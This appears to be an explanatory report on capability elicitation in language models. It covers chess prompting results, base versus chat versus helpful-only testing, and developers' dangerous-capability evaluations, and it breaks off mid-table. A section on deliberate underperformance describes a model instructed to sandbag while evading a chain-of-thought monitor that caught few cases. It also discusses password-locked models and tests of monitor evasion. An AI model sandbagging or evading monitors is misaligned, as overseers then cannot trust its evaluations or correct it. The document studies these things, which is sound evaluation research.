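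The grandmaster prompt changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the title helped. Carlini's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800. Carlini thought these details made little difference but did not test this systematically.

Chapman (2024), in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, tested how the prompt affects the chess play of the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. Chapman gave the model positions from recorded games, asked for the next move and used Stockfish to judge it. Asking for play "at a 2000 elo level" hardly changed the results, but the model played markedly better when it continued games between strong players (rated at least 1800 on Lichess) than games between weak ones (below 1400).

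The moves themselves may therefore be a stronger cue to the expected standard of play than a label is. Carlini found something similar with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The model did only half as well on a set of chess puzzles when Carlini replaced the real history of each position with a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same board. Carlini couldn't tell whether the model was imitating weak players or had lost track of the board because the moves were so unusual.

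Other small changes to Chapman's prompt had large effects. Repeating the instruction to give only a move improved play a great deal, while adding three examples of move notation made it worse. One of those examples, "aRxd3#", was not valid notation, which may be part of the reason.

### What fine-tuning did not bring out

Chapman presented games to the chat model in two main ways, either with all the moves so far in a single user message or with the moves split into alternating user and assistant messages. Among the prompts that reliably produced chess notation, the best led to an illegal move about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. Given a PGN record, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move only 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

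These rates matter because one illegal move can lose a game. If errors are independent, a player who makes an illegal move 5% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one (0.95⁴⁰). At 0.25%, the chance is 90%. With the best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were hard to distinguish in quality from the completion model's. Much of the chat model's weakness therefore came from its illegal moves.

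Chapman then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt format, using the best of several sampled moves as the training answers. The versions trained on single-message games came to make illegal moves at similar rates and often chose the same move. The versions trained on games split across messages remained clearly worse, and agreed with the first group less often than the original model did when it saw the whole game in one message. None of the fine-tuned models played legal moves as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

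Fine-tuning on a poor format therefore failed to bring out an ability that the same model showed with a better format. It is unclear how general this result is. Commenters pointed out that Chapman might have used too little data, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably used a light form of LoRA. More training, or training all the weights, might have eliminated the difference.

### Dynomight's tests of 13 models

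In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight extended the comparison to 13 language models. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* reports their games against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Dynomight gave every model the same prompt, which asked it to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation. Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves. This was not possible with the OpenAI models, so they got up to ten tries to produce a legal move before one was chosen at random.

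Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. The open base models were weak, and the gap between base and chat versions was much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's completion model and its chat models. Dynomight offered four explanations:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some network designs are better suited to chess than others.
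- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model may need a large enough share of chess to learn it.

The open base models' poor play is evidence against the first explanation, but it is not decisive. A commenter objected that Dynomight gave these models an instruction-style prompt, which does not suit base models. They might have played better if prompted with a plain game record.

A week later Dynomight published a second post, which Willison (2024) summarises in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Two changes to the prompt brought the chat model GPT-4o almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples of a game record and a legal next move, and the other was to have GPT-4o write out the entire game before adding its move. Writing out the game puts an unbroken record directly before the model's next move, even within a chat reply.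 Dynomight also found that listing the legal moves made the play worse.

This recovery came from changing only the prompt, so tuning had not erased GPT-4o's ability to play. The second explanation is still possible. Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pretraining data included PGN games, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI may have given its other models similar data, which would explain why no other company's models had shown much talent for chess by then.

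### Chess in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning training has since changed which models play best. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could request the board or a list of legal moves, but saw no record of earlier moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, while non-reasoning models won 0.7% and lost 71.9% because they failed to give a valid command or move. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won all 30 games against the random player on its medium-effort setting, but on its low-effort setting it rated only 758 Elo against a chess engine.

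GPT-4o won one of 30 games against the random player and drew 27. Dynomight's prompt had made a version of the same model play nearly as well as another model with a rating of around 1800. The opponents and set-ups differed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the prompt's effect exactly, but a tester who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated GPT-4o's chess ability.

The set-up matters for reasoning models too. When Kolasani and colleagues gave o4-mini on low effort the board and legal moves directly, leaving it only the command for making a move, its score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Adding the earlier moves to the original set-up raised the score only to 76.7%, within the margin of error for 30 games. The record of moves that helped gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct so much may be less useful to a model that can work through the position in writing.

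Results from 2026 also vary with the test. In April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed two rankings from one chess leaderboard. Google's gemini-3-pro-preview led the "continuation" ranking at 1810 Elo, and gemini-3.1-pro-preview led the "reasoning" ranking at 1869. In July, *ChessBench* (2026) described the results of frontier models as novice-level and attributed this to their failure to keep track of the board, which also led to illegal moves. Giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, whereas such a list had hurt play in Dynomight's tests.

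Language models can also reach much higher ratings with help from a chess engine. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model rated 2697. It contains a chess engine's network and a language model that takes the network's activity as input and expresses the network's evaluation in words. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), the rating drops to 514 without the engine network. Because the language model had learned to rely on that network, it might have reached a higher rating if it had been trained alone.

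### Teaching a small chat model to play

To test what chess training can add to a chat model, Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 120 million tokens, mostly chess positions paired with an engine's best move or best sequence of moves. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on chess tasks. The table compares the results with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open reasoning model from OpenAI.

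| Measure | Qwen before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen moves that were legal | 8% | 54% | 98% | 94% |
| Quality of the legal moves (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Picking the best of five moves | 19% | 31% | 62% | 57% |
| Picking the worst of five moves | 21% | 31% | 64% | 79% |
| Listing a piece's legal moves (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

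The trained model did better than gpt-oss-120b on the first three measures and worse on the other two. It still played full games poorly against o3, perhaps because its training concentrated on later stages of the game. After training, 22% of its moves were trivial ones, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, up from 6% before.

The starting score of 8% may understate what Qwen already knew. Every prompt showed the board as a text diagram and asked for moves in coordinate notation, such as "e2e4", although standard notation may be more common in training data. The team did not try prompting with a plain game record. Still, the model probably learned a good deal of new chess, given the amount of training and the gains on all five measures.

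The results also show that a chat model can learn to play legal chess from chat prompts, so the chat format is not a permanent barrier. The format hurts performance most when the model learned the skill from a different kind of text and has had little practice using it in conversation.

### What carries over to mathematics

The strongest evidence from chess is for the effect of format, because several experiments changed only the prompt. There is also a good case that training data matters. A suitable prompt does little for a model trained on few games, and the open models of 2024 played badly even when restricted to legal moves.

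The effect of chat fine-tuning itself is much less certain. OpenAI has not said whether gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from the same base model, so the remaining difference in illegal moves could come from pretraining, chat tuning or the chat template. A cleaner test would prompt a base model and its chat version with the same game records, with and without the template. The base model would have to play well enough for a drop in playing strength to be detectable.

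Format affects mathematics scores similarly. LLaMA-65B did far better at arithmetic after a LaTeX command than after "Calculate:". Eight worked examples nearly closed the large GSM8K gap that Munjal and colleagues found. As with GPT-4o, the examples may have led the models back to a kind of text in which they could use what they had learned.

Word problems are less exposed to this mismatch than chess. Pretraining text contains mathematics in many forms, including questions followed by answers, which resemble a chat. Developers also train chat models on large numbers of mathematics problems, but rarely on chess. In addition, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct chose its moves without writing any reasoning, whereas a chat model's score on a long word problem depends heavily on whether it writes out the steps. A chat-style question without worked examples can still hide mathematical ability, but the size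 of the losses in chess can't be used to estimate how much.

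## The argument over which version of a model to test

If a prompt can hide a model's chess ability and fine-tuning can hide its ability to do mathematics, evaluators have to decide which version of a model to test. The choice matters most for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a network, because a developer may treat a low score as a reason to release the model with fewer safeguards.

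### Scores as lower bounds

A model that solves a problem by legitimate means clearly has the ability to solve it. A model that fails might still succeed with another prompt, better tools or a little training. If s(v, m) is the score of version v tested with method m, then

ability ≥ max s(v, m)

where the maximum covers every version and method the tester has tried. The best estimate of ability is therefore the highest of those scores, and a chat-only test understates ability whenever another version or method would score higher. "Ability" here means what people could get from any version they can obtain. A base model's score doesn't put a strict lower bound on what its chat version can do, because fine-tuning may have erased the skill.

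However many attempts fail, a test result is still only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example. In the original set-up, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a public test. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several.

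Measured scores can also be too high. Lucky guesses and memorised solutions inflate them, and so does reporting only the best of several scores. Suppose a tester tries five methods on 100 tasks, and each method has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the five will average about 56%. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to improve their methods on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, which removes most of the bias from picking the highest score.

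### A threshold that the chat score misses

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete half of 200 hacking tasks. These invented results show how the choice of version could decide the outcome:

| Version and method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model, worked examples in the prompt | 31% |
| Chat model, standard prompt | 38% |
| Chat model, better tools | 46% |
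| Chat model, fine-tuned on similar tasks | 57% |

The fine-tuned version scores two standard errors above the threshold, but the chat model with the standard prompt seems to be safely below it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so adding more tasks would narrow it and make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Testing the base model as well would not have helped in this case, because it scored lowest.

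Which scores matter depends on who could reproduce them. The fine-tuned score matters a great deal if the weights are public or stolen, but less if outsiders can only send prompts to the chat model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that evaluators match the effort of a motivated bad actor and test models whose abilities no safeguard suppresses. It concedes that there is no clear stopping point, since further improvement is always possible. The effort of human users is also a poor guide to the risk from a system that acts on its own, since such a system might use abilities that nobody has managed to bring out.

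### The case for testing base models

Around 2024, Google DeepMind tested for dangerous capabilities in RLHF-trained models rather than their base models. This worried some safety researchers, who pointed out that RLHF trains a model to stop showing a behaviour without guaranteeing that the underlying ability is gone.

They illustrated the problem with an imaginary chess program whose trainers reward it for giving opponents a hard game and punish it for winning. The program would get a low Elo rating because it would always lose. To lose narrowly to both beginners and masters, however, it would have to keep much of its chess knowledge, and it might gain more. Testing the base program seems like an easy precaution, since its rating would reflect the knowledge it had before this training. But that rating would not reflect anything the training had added, and the researchers who proposed the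 precaution had no solution to that.

Some of the evidence in earlier sections supports them, including LLaMA2-Chat's losses on word problems and the base model that stopped opening its reasoning block after Sheikh's fine-tuning. GPT-4 is a weaker example. OpenAI compared it before and after RLHF on a range of exams and found almost no difference on average, but its score on AP Calculus BC fell by 9 percentage points. The multiple-choice part has only 45 questions, so the drop may be about four questions.

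Another argument for testing base models is that they may show abilities nobody thought to look for. Users of GPT-4's base model have described it working out who wrote a draft from the text alone. It reportedly recognised the researcher Eric Drexler this way. A chat model trained to avoid unsupported claims may decline to guess, even if it could guess correctly. The reports about GPT-4 are anecdotes, and without a count of wrong guesses they can't show how strong the ability is.

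### The case for a helpful-only model

Critics of this proposal reply that the chess comparison misrepresents developers' incentives. Developers want to sell models that write software and carry out long tasks, so they train hard for the abilities that worry evaluators most, which is more like training a chess program to win. The critics also expect base models to do badly on long, open-ended tasks even after a lot of work on the prompts. If so, a base model's low score would be falsely reassuring.

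They accept that chat models may refuse or perform poorly when a request looks harmful. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows how much refusals can hide a model's ability. When asked open-ended questions about dangerous chemistry, GPT-4o complied 50% of the time, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied only 10 to 15% of the time. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% for accuracy, compared with 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. These scores apparently come from multiple-choice questions, which the models almost never refused. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have rated o1 about the same as Gemini.

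The critics propose testing a helpful-only model, which a developer trains to follow instructions as well as possible, without training it to refuse. Some supporters of base-model testing agree that such a model would score higher than the base model, possibly much higher, but one of their reservations is that creating it might itself be dangerous.

Testing a helpful-only model avoids the problem of refusals, but the model may still skip its reasoning or reason in an unfamiliar style, like the fine-tuned models described earlier. So the critics have a strong case when it comes to abilities that the developer trains and measures, but a weaker one for abilities that post-training neglects.

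### Tuning the base model for the test

A compromise is to fine-tune the base model on the kind of task in the test. This teaches it the required format and tools without teaching it to refuse. Testing a model after training it on similar examples has long been standard practice in machine learning.

Enough training can create an ability instead of revealing one. If someone trained a model on a billion tokens of virology papers, its score on a virology test would probably rise, but the higher score would be weak evidence of what the model could do before. This matters a great deal when the question is whether chat fine-tuning erased a skill. It matters less for a decision about misuse, because if a plausible attacker could afford the same training, the resulting ability is part of the risk whether or not the model had it beforehand.

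Fine-tuning can also miss abilities, as Chapman found with chess. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that fine-tuning does not help to estimate what a model could gain from tools or a better scaffold. It also states that only a few natural cases were known in which prompting failed to bring out an ability the model had, so the researchers made artificial ones by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Evaluators can check their methods on such a model because they already know it has the ability. METR recommends this kind of check.

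### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The critics could point to an experiment METR published in March 2024. It measured how much OpenAI's post-training, and then METR's own further work, improved GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks from 12 families. The tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs, a small machine learning experiment and hard science questions that the model could research online. Question answering and reasoning made up about three fifths of the score. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need.

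| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic, with an example of agent behaviour in the prompt | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 release | Best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The best one added tools for browsing, editing files and organising its reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

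METR estimates that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it, and that after that, further large gains may be hard to find.

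Evaluators who can't try every method may add a safety margin to the score. To cover METR's best result for GPT-4, an evaluator would have needed a margin of about 8 points if they started from the June 2023 release and about 33 points if they started from the base model.

The size of the base model's deficit is uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on its prompts and thought that more work would probably narrow the gap. It also left out some families of tasks in which an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a post-trained model, failed every task it tried, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. Other limits may have had the opposite effect. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI's training may have left more room to improve.

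### Base models on agent tasks in 2026

Two experiments from October 2026 show how much the missing work on prompts can matter. Both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, the model must navigate a project's files and edit the code until its tests pass.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave six base models only the description of each problem. The last column shows the score of each model's post-trained version, in most cases as its developer reported it.

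| Model | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 38.8 |

An evaluator who tested only the base models would have concluded that five of the six could not do this work at all, including the two that became the best at it. Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's score reflects familiarity with text formatted like agent tasks more than coding skill.

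Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, designed the test around continuing a document, which base models do well. They wrote each run as a log, with free text for the reasoning and tags around each command and its result. The log began with three steps from a post-trained model's attempt at the same problem. The team checked that these steps did not give away the solution. If the base model repeated itself or tried to submit without editing anything, it got one hint.

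Here are the results for Qwen3.5-35B's base model:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| JSON log | 4.3% |
| Tagged log, no opening steps | 24.0% |
| Tagged log, one opening step | 27.7% |
| Tagged log, three opening steps | 33.0% |
| Same, on all 500 problems | 34.2% |
| Same, with a different scaffold | 39.2% |

The first four rows use the same 100 problems. The weights never changed, yet the score varied ninefold. Some of that variation comes from outside help, since the opening steps can point to relevant files, but the model solved almost a quarter of the problems without those steps.

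The post-trained models still did better. In the scaffold used for the 34.2% result, Qwen's post-trained version solved 49.4%. The base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 37.7%, and the post-trained version solved 74.0%. Qin and colleagues caution that the set-ups differed, so the gaps do not measure the effect of post-training alone. The post-trained Qwen's score also depends on the set-up, since Yu and colleagues list it as 69.2%.

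Much of the difference was that the base models more often failed to finish the task. Qwen's base model ran tests in 86% of its attempts, but after a failed test it made a valid new edit only 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. MiMo's base model ended 35% of its attempts without changing any code, compared with 1.6% for its post-trained version. Base models were also inconsistent. MiMo's solved 59% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight.

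Small error rates compound over long tasks, which helps to explain the zeros. In a model that Qin's team built, the share of valid commands rose from 79.8% early in pretraining to 97.1% at the next stage. If a single invalid command ended a run, that improvement would raise the chance of getting through 30 steps from 0.1% to 41%. Real agents can often recover from an invalid command, but they also need more than valid commands to succeed. At the later stage, the model still solved only 10% of the problems. Its score reached 27% after the team added agent logs to the pretraining data and trained it on longer documents, so "base" is as loose a label here as it was for Olmo 3.

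In its guidelines, METR calls failures such as refusals and badly formatted commands "spurious", because a small fix removes them on almost every task. It recommends correcting these failures before scoring, but leaving in place mistakes, such as faulty technical reasoning, that the evaluator has tried and failed to fix. By this standard, many of the zeros are probably spurious. METR says its categories are informed guesses that it had not tested.

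The same two studies also tried fine-tuning the base models as a compromise. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 70,000 examples. The larger Qwen3.5 model improved only from 34.2% to 37.5%, so the prompts had already brought out most of the ability that this training could. The older Qwen3-30B improved more, from 7.4% to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues trained three models on 16.8 billion tokens, after which Qwen3.5-35B solved 61.2% and Nemotron Super, which had scored zero, solved 53.1%. After that much training, we can't tell whether the models already had the ability or learned it from the training.

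Another test by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence that some of it was. They replayed successful attempts by other models and let a base model take over just before the edit that fixed the code. From that point, Nemotron Super solved 34.6% of a different set of software problems at least once in 32 attempts. The other models had already done much of the work, so this shows that the base model could often write a repair, but not that it could have found the fault.

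### Which tasks favour which version

Post-trained models do better on long tasks with tools, and no base model in these experiments came close to the best of them. Base models are most competitive when the test resembles ordinary documents, such as chess records, or when a program can check many varied answers. They may also do better at tasks that chat training discourages, such as guessing who wrote a text. On short mathematics problems, either version can score higher, depending on the prompt and the post-training.

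When a chat model refuses a task, a helpful-only version is the natural comparison, and a base model is a poor substitute if the task needs many steps. The base model is more useful when the chat model attempts a problem and does surprisingly badly. If the base model can solve the problem after seeing a few worked examples, the evaluator has reason to suspect that chat training suppressed the ability, and to try other prompts or a little fine-tuning. If the base model fails too, both versions may lack the ability, or neither test may have brought it out.

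METR's rule is to use the version that performs best, or to explain why the versions tested should be the strongest. The best version can differ between tasks, so an evaluator can try every version on a small sample of each kind of task, then spend most of the effort on whichever does best for that kind.

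## How developers and outside evaluators draw out ability now

When Anthropic and OpenAI look for dangerous abilities, they test helpful-only models and snapshots from earlier in training as well as the public chat model. OpenAI also adjusts some scores for refusals. These measures deal with refusals better than with lost reasoning.

### The versions that developers test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells testers to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. They should use the highest settings, the best available scaffold and a version that almost never refuses, and add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound.

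Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the company no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI had acknowledged in an earlier version of the framework that fine-tuning may bring out more ability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version in August 2026, so the rule may have changed.

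OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect a score. OpenAI gave the model four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and scored each twice. The last column gives the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
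| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the model passes the threshold only after the adjustment. That test has 60 questions, so the two percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, uses a third method and leaves refused questions out. The three methods would give

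refusals counted as wrong: 38/60 = 63%

refusals left out: 38/44 = 86%

refusals counted as correct: 54/60 = 90%

Leaving refusals out of the score assumes the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others. Counting refusals as correct gives the highest score the model could have reached by also answering the refused questions, but a better prompt might still raise its score on the questions it did answer.

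OpenAI also ran a helpful-only model on some harder biological tests, and it didn't always do better than the release version. At predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the release version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two other prediction tests, and both versions scored zero on a fourth. These differences are small and may be noise, but they are a good reason to test both versions and report the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

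Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights but different safeguards. In most tests where people worked with the model on biological or chemical problems, they used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Several automated scores also came from that snapshot, because the release model tended to refuse. Anthropic used the final model for automated tests related to novel weapons.

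Even the helpful-only model sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The card's summary attributes its evaluations to the final snapshot, so readers have to check the detailed sections to see which version produced each score.

The card also gives a small example of how test software can change a ranking. Anthropic updated a virology test to support the thinking settings of newer models. Claude Opus 5 had led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 with the old software, but it trailed by 0.55 to 0.59 with the new version. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

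Neither company lists a base model among the versions it used for these biological tests, so the tests could miss a reasoning ability that post-training suppressed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, includes general abilities such as tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding in its risk assessments. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation.

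Anthropic gives outside testers versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, under its compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published its own framework for the same rules in May.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another model rate sandbagging in 500 test transcripts from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and 300 from Mythos 5.1 itself. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10.

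OpenAI's experiments suggest that evaluators who read transcripts can miss sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Astra's accuracy on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told the model to sandbag. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. The experiments show that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, but not that it does so without being told.

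Fine-tuning may restore hidden ability. In the password-locked models described earlier, training on a few good solutions was often enough.

### What outsiders can test

Outside evaluators usually work through an API, a connection that lets them send requests to a model on the developer's computers. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, hoping to establish an upper bound on the model's ability quickly, but it would have needed more hard tasks to do so.

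For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information about current and earlier models, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and again relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. METR would have had limited means of noticing if Anthropic's own tests had failed to bring out an ability.

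The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI's card, Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people about 31 minutes, while OpenAI's previous model had the same chance on problems that take 3.6 minutes. A chat model that skips written reasoning may therefore lose less today than the models in earlier sections did. The institute warned that familiar problems might have inflated the estimate. It also ran out of time to finish testing whether Astra can evade monitoring during agent tasks.

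An outside evaluator with API access can change the prompt, the sampling settings and the tools. They need the developer's permission to run the base model. They also need it to retrain the chat model, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. So for most closed models, only the developer can check whether chat fine-tuning suppressed an ability.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, remove its refusals and keep using it as better methods appear. Many developers of open models also publish the base version, which is why so much of the research on chat fine-tuning uses Qwen and Llama.

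### What each method costs

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published in 2023, offers a way to compare methods. Its "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. If s(C) is the score of a model pretrained with compute C, and s′(C) is its score with the added method, the gain g satisfies

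s(gC) = s′(C)

Suppose a new tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and without the tool a model would need five times the pretraining compute to reach 50%. The gain is then 5.

Epoch AI found gains typically between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks, for models from 2023 or earlier. The one-time cost was always below 10% of the cost of pretraining, and often below 0.1%, but some methods made each use of the model up to about 100 times as expensive. Because of such gains, a model that tests safe at release may not stay safe, and Epoch AI recommends that safety policies include a buffer for later improvements.

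**Few-shot prompting of the base model** requires no training and little compute, though finding a good prompt can take days. It can miss abilities that involve using tools over many steps, as METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggests.

**Helpful-only training** requires the developer to repeat post-training without the examples and rewards that teach refusal, or to train the refusals away afterwards. Either way, the developer must pay for extra training and then guard a model that will assist with almost anything. A helpful-only version made from an early snapshot may also lack abilities that the final model gained later.

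**Fine-tuning on task examples** means training the model on solutions to some of the problems and measuring its score on the rest. A light method such as LoRA needs little compute, but someone has to supply good solutions, and the training may teach the ability instead of revealing it.

**Drawing many samples** multiplies the cost of running the model by the number of samples and requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. OpenAI used five attempts per problem on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any attempt takes complete control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the result. In one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled from 2024.

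**Better agent software** can take a lot of engineering, and the benefit is hard to predict. In February 2026, METR compared its own agent software, or scaffolds, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. METR's ReAct scaffold is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In its Triframe scaffold, several copies of the model propose actions and several other copies rate the proposals.

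METR measured how long a task each combination of model and scaffold could complete, then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold won. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

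The specialised software had its own problems. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following a plan that had stopped working. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in 2026. They used public results for 18 models on tests of coding, web browsing and scientific work, many of them run with both a general scaffold and one built for the test. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the same change helped some models and hurt others.

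The two results are compatible because METR measured how much its agents could do with large token budgets, while the hundredfold figure is a difference in cost. Gundlach and colleagues also compared most scaffolds with a single general one, which may have been a weak baseline, and the specialised scaffolds may work well only on the tests they were built for. To estimate a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

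### A test plan for multi-step arithmetic

The following plan tests whether a model can solve word problems that need several steps of arithmetic, and whether chat fine-tuning has suppressed that ability. The tester needs the weights of both the base model and the chat model.

| Stage | What to do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Write 700 new problems with whole-number answers spread between 0 and 99,999. Use 200 to choose prompts and keep 500 for the final test. | Memorised solutions, lucky guesses and a prompt that only happens to suit the test questions |
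| Versions | Test the base model, the chat model and, if available, a checkpoint from between SFT and reinforcement learning. Add a helpful-only model if the chat model refuses any problems. | Blaming one stage of training for the effect of another |
| Prompts | Try the bare question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and eight worked examples, each with and without the chat template. If the model has a reasoning block, also try opening it. | A format that suits only one version, and a habit of answering without reasoning |
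| Sampling | Draw 64 answers per problem from every version at a temperature of 0.6. Set a token limit that cuts off fewer than 1% of answers. | Varied answers from one version and near copies from the other, and unfinished solutions |
| Grading | Use one program that finds the final number and ignores units, commas and spaces. Run a second grader, and check 100 answers per version by hand, including those on which the graders disagree. | Correct answers in an unexpected format |
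| Retraining | If the chat model still does worse, train it briefly on the base model's written reasoning about ordinary chat prompts. Test it after 5 and 20 updates, and give the base model the same training as a control. | Mistaking a suppressed ability for an erased one |

The final test should give each version two prompts, the shared set of eight worked examples and whichever prompt worked best for that version on the 200 practice problems. Two versions would require 2 × 2 × 500 × 64 = 128,000 answers, or 512 million tokens at 4,000 tokens per answer. Drawing 16 answers instead of 64 would cut that to a quarter but would miss rarer solutions.

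Luck should hardly matter, because a model that guessed at random among 100,000 values would be right at least once in 64 tries on only about 0.06% of the problems.

To compare the versions, the tester can calculate a difference dᵢ for each problem, which is the base model's share of correct answers minus the chat model's. The average of these differences is the gap, and its standard error is

s / √n

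where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of problems. If the average gap is 5 points and s is 35 points, the standard error is 35/√500, or about 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the versions problem by problem usually gives a smaller error than comparing two overall scores, because many problems are easy or hard for both.

The pattern of results then points to a cause:

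| Result | Most likely explanation |
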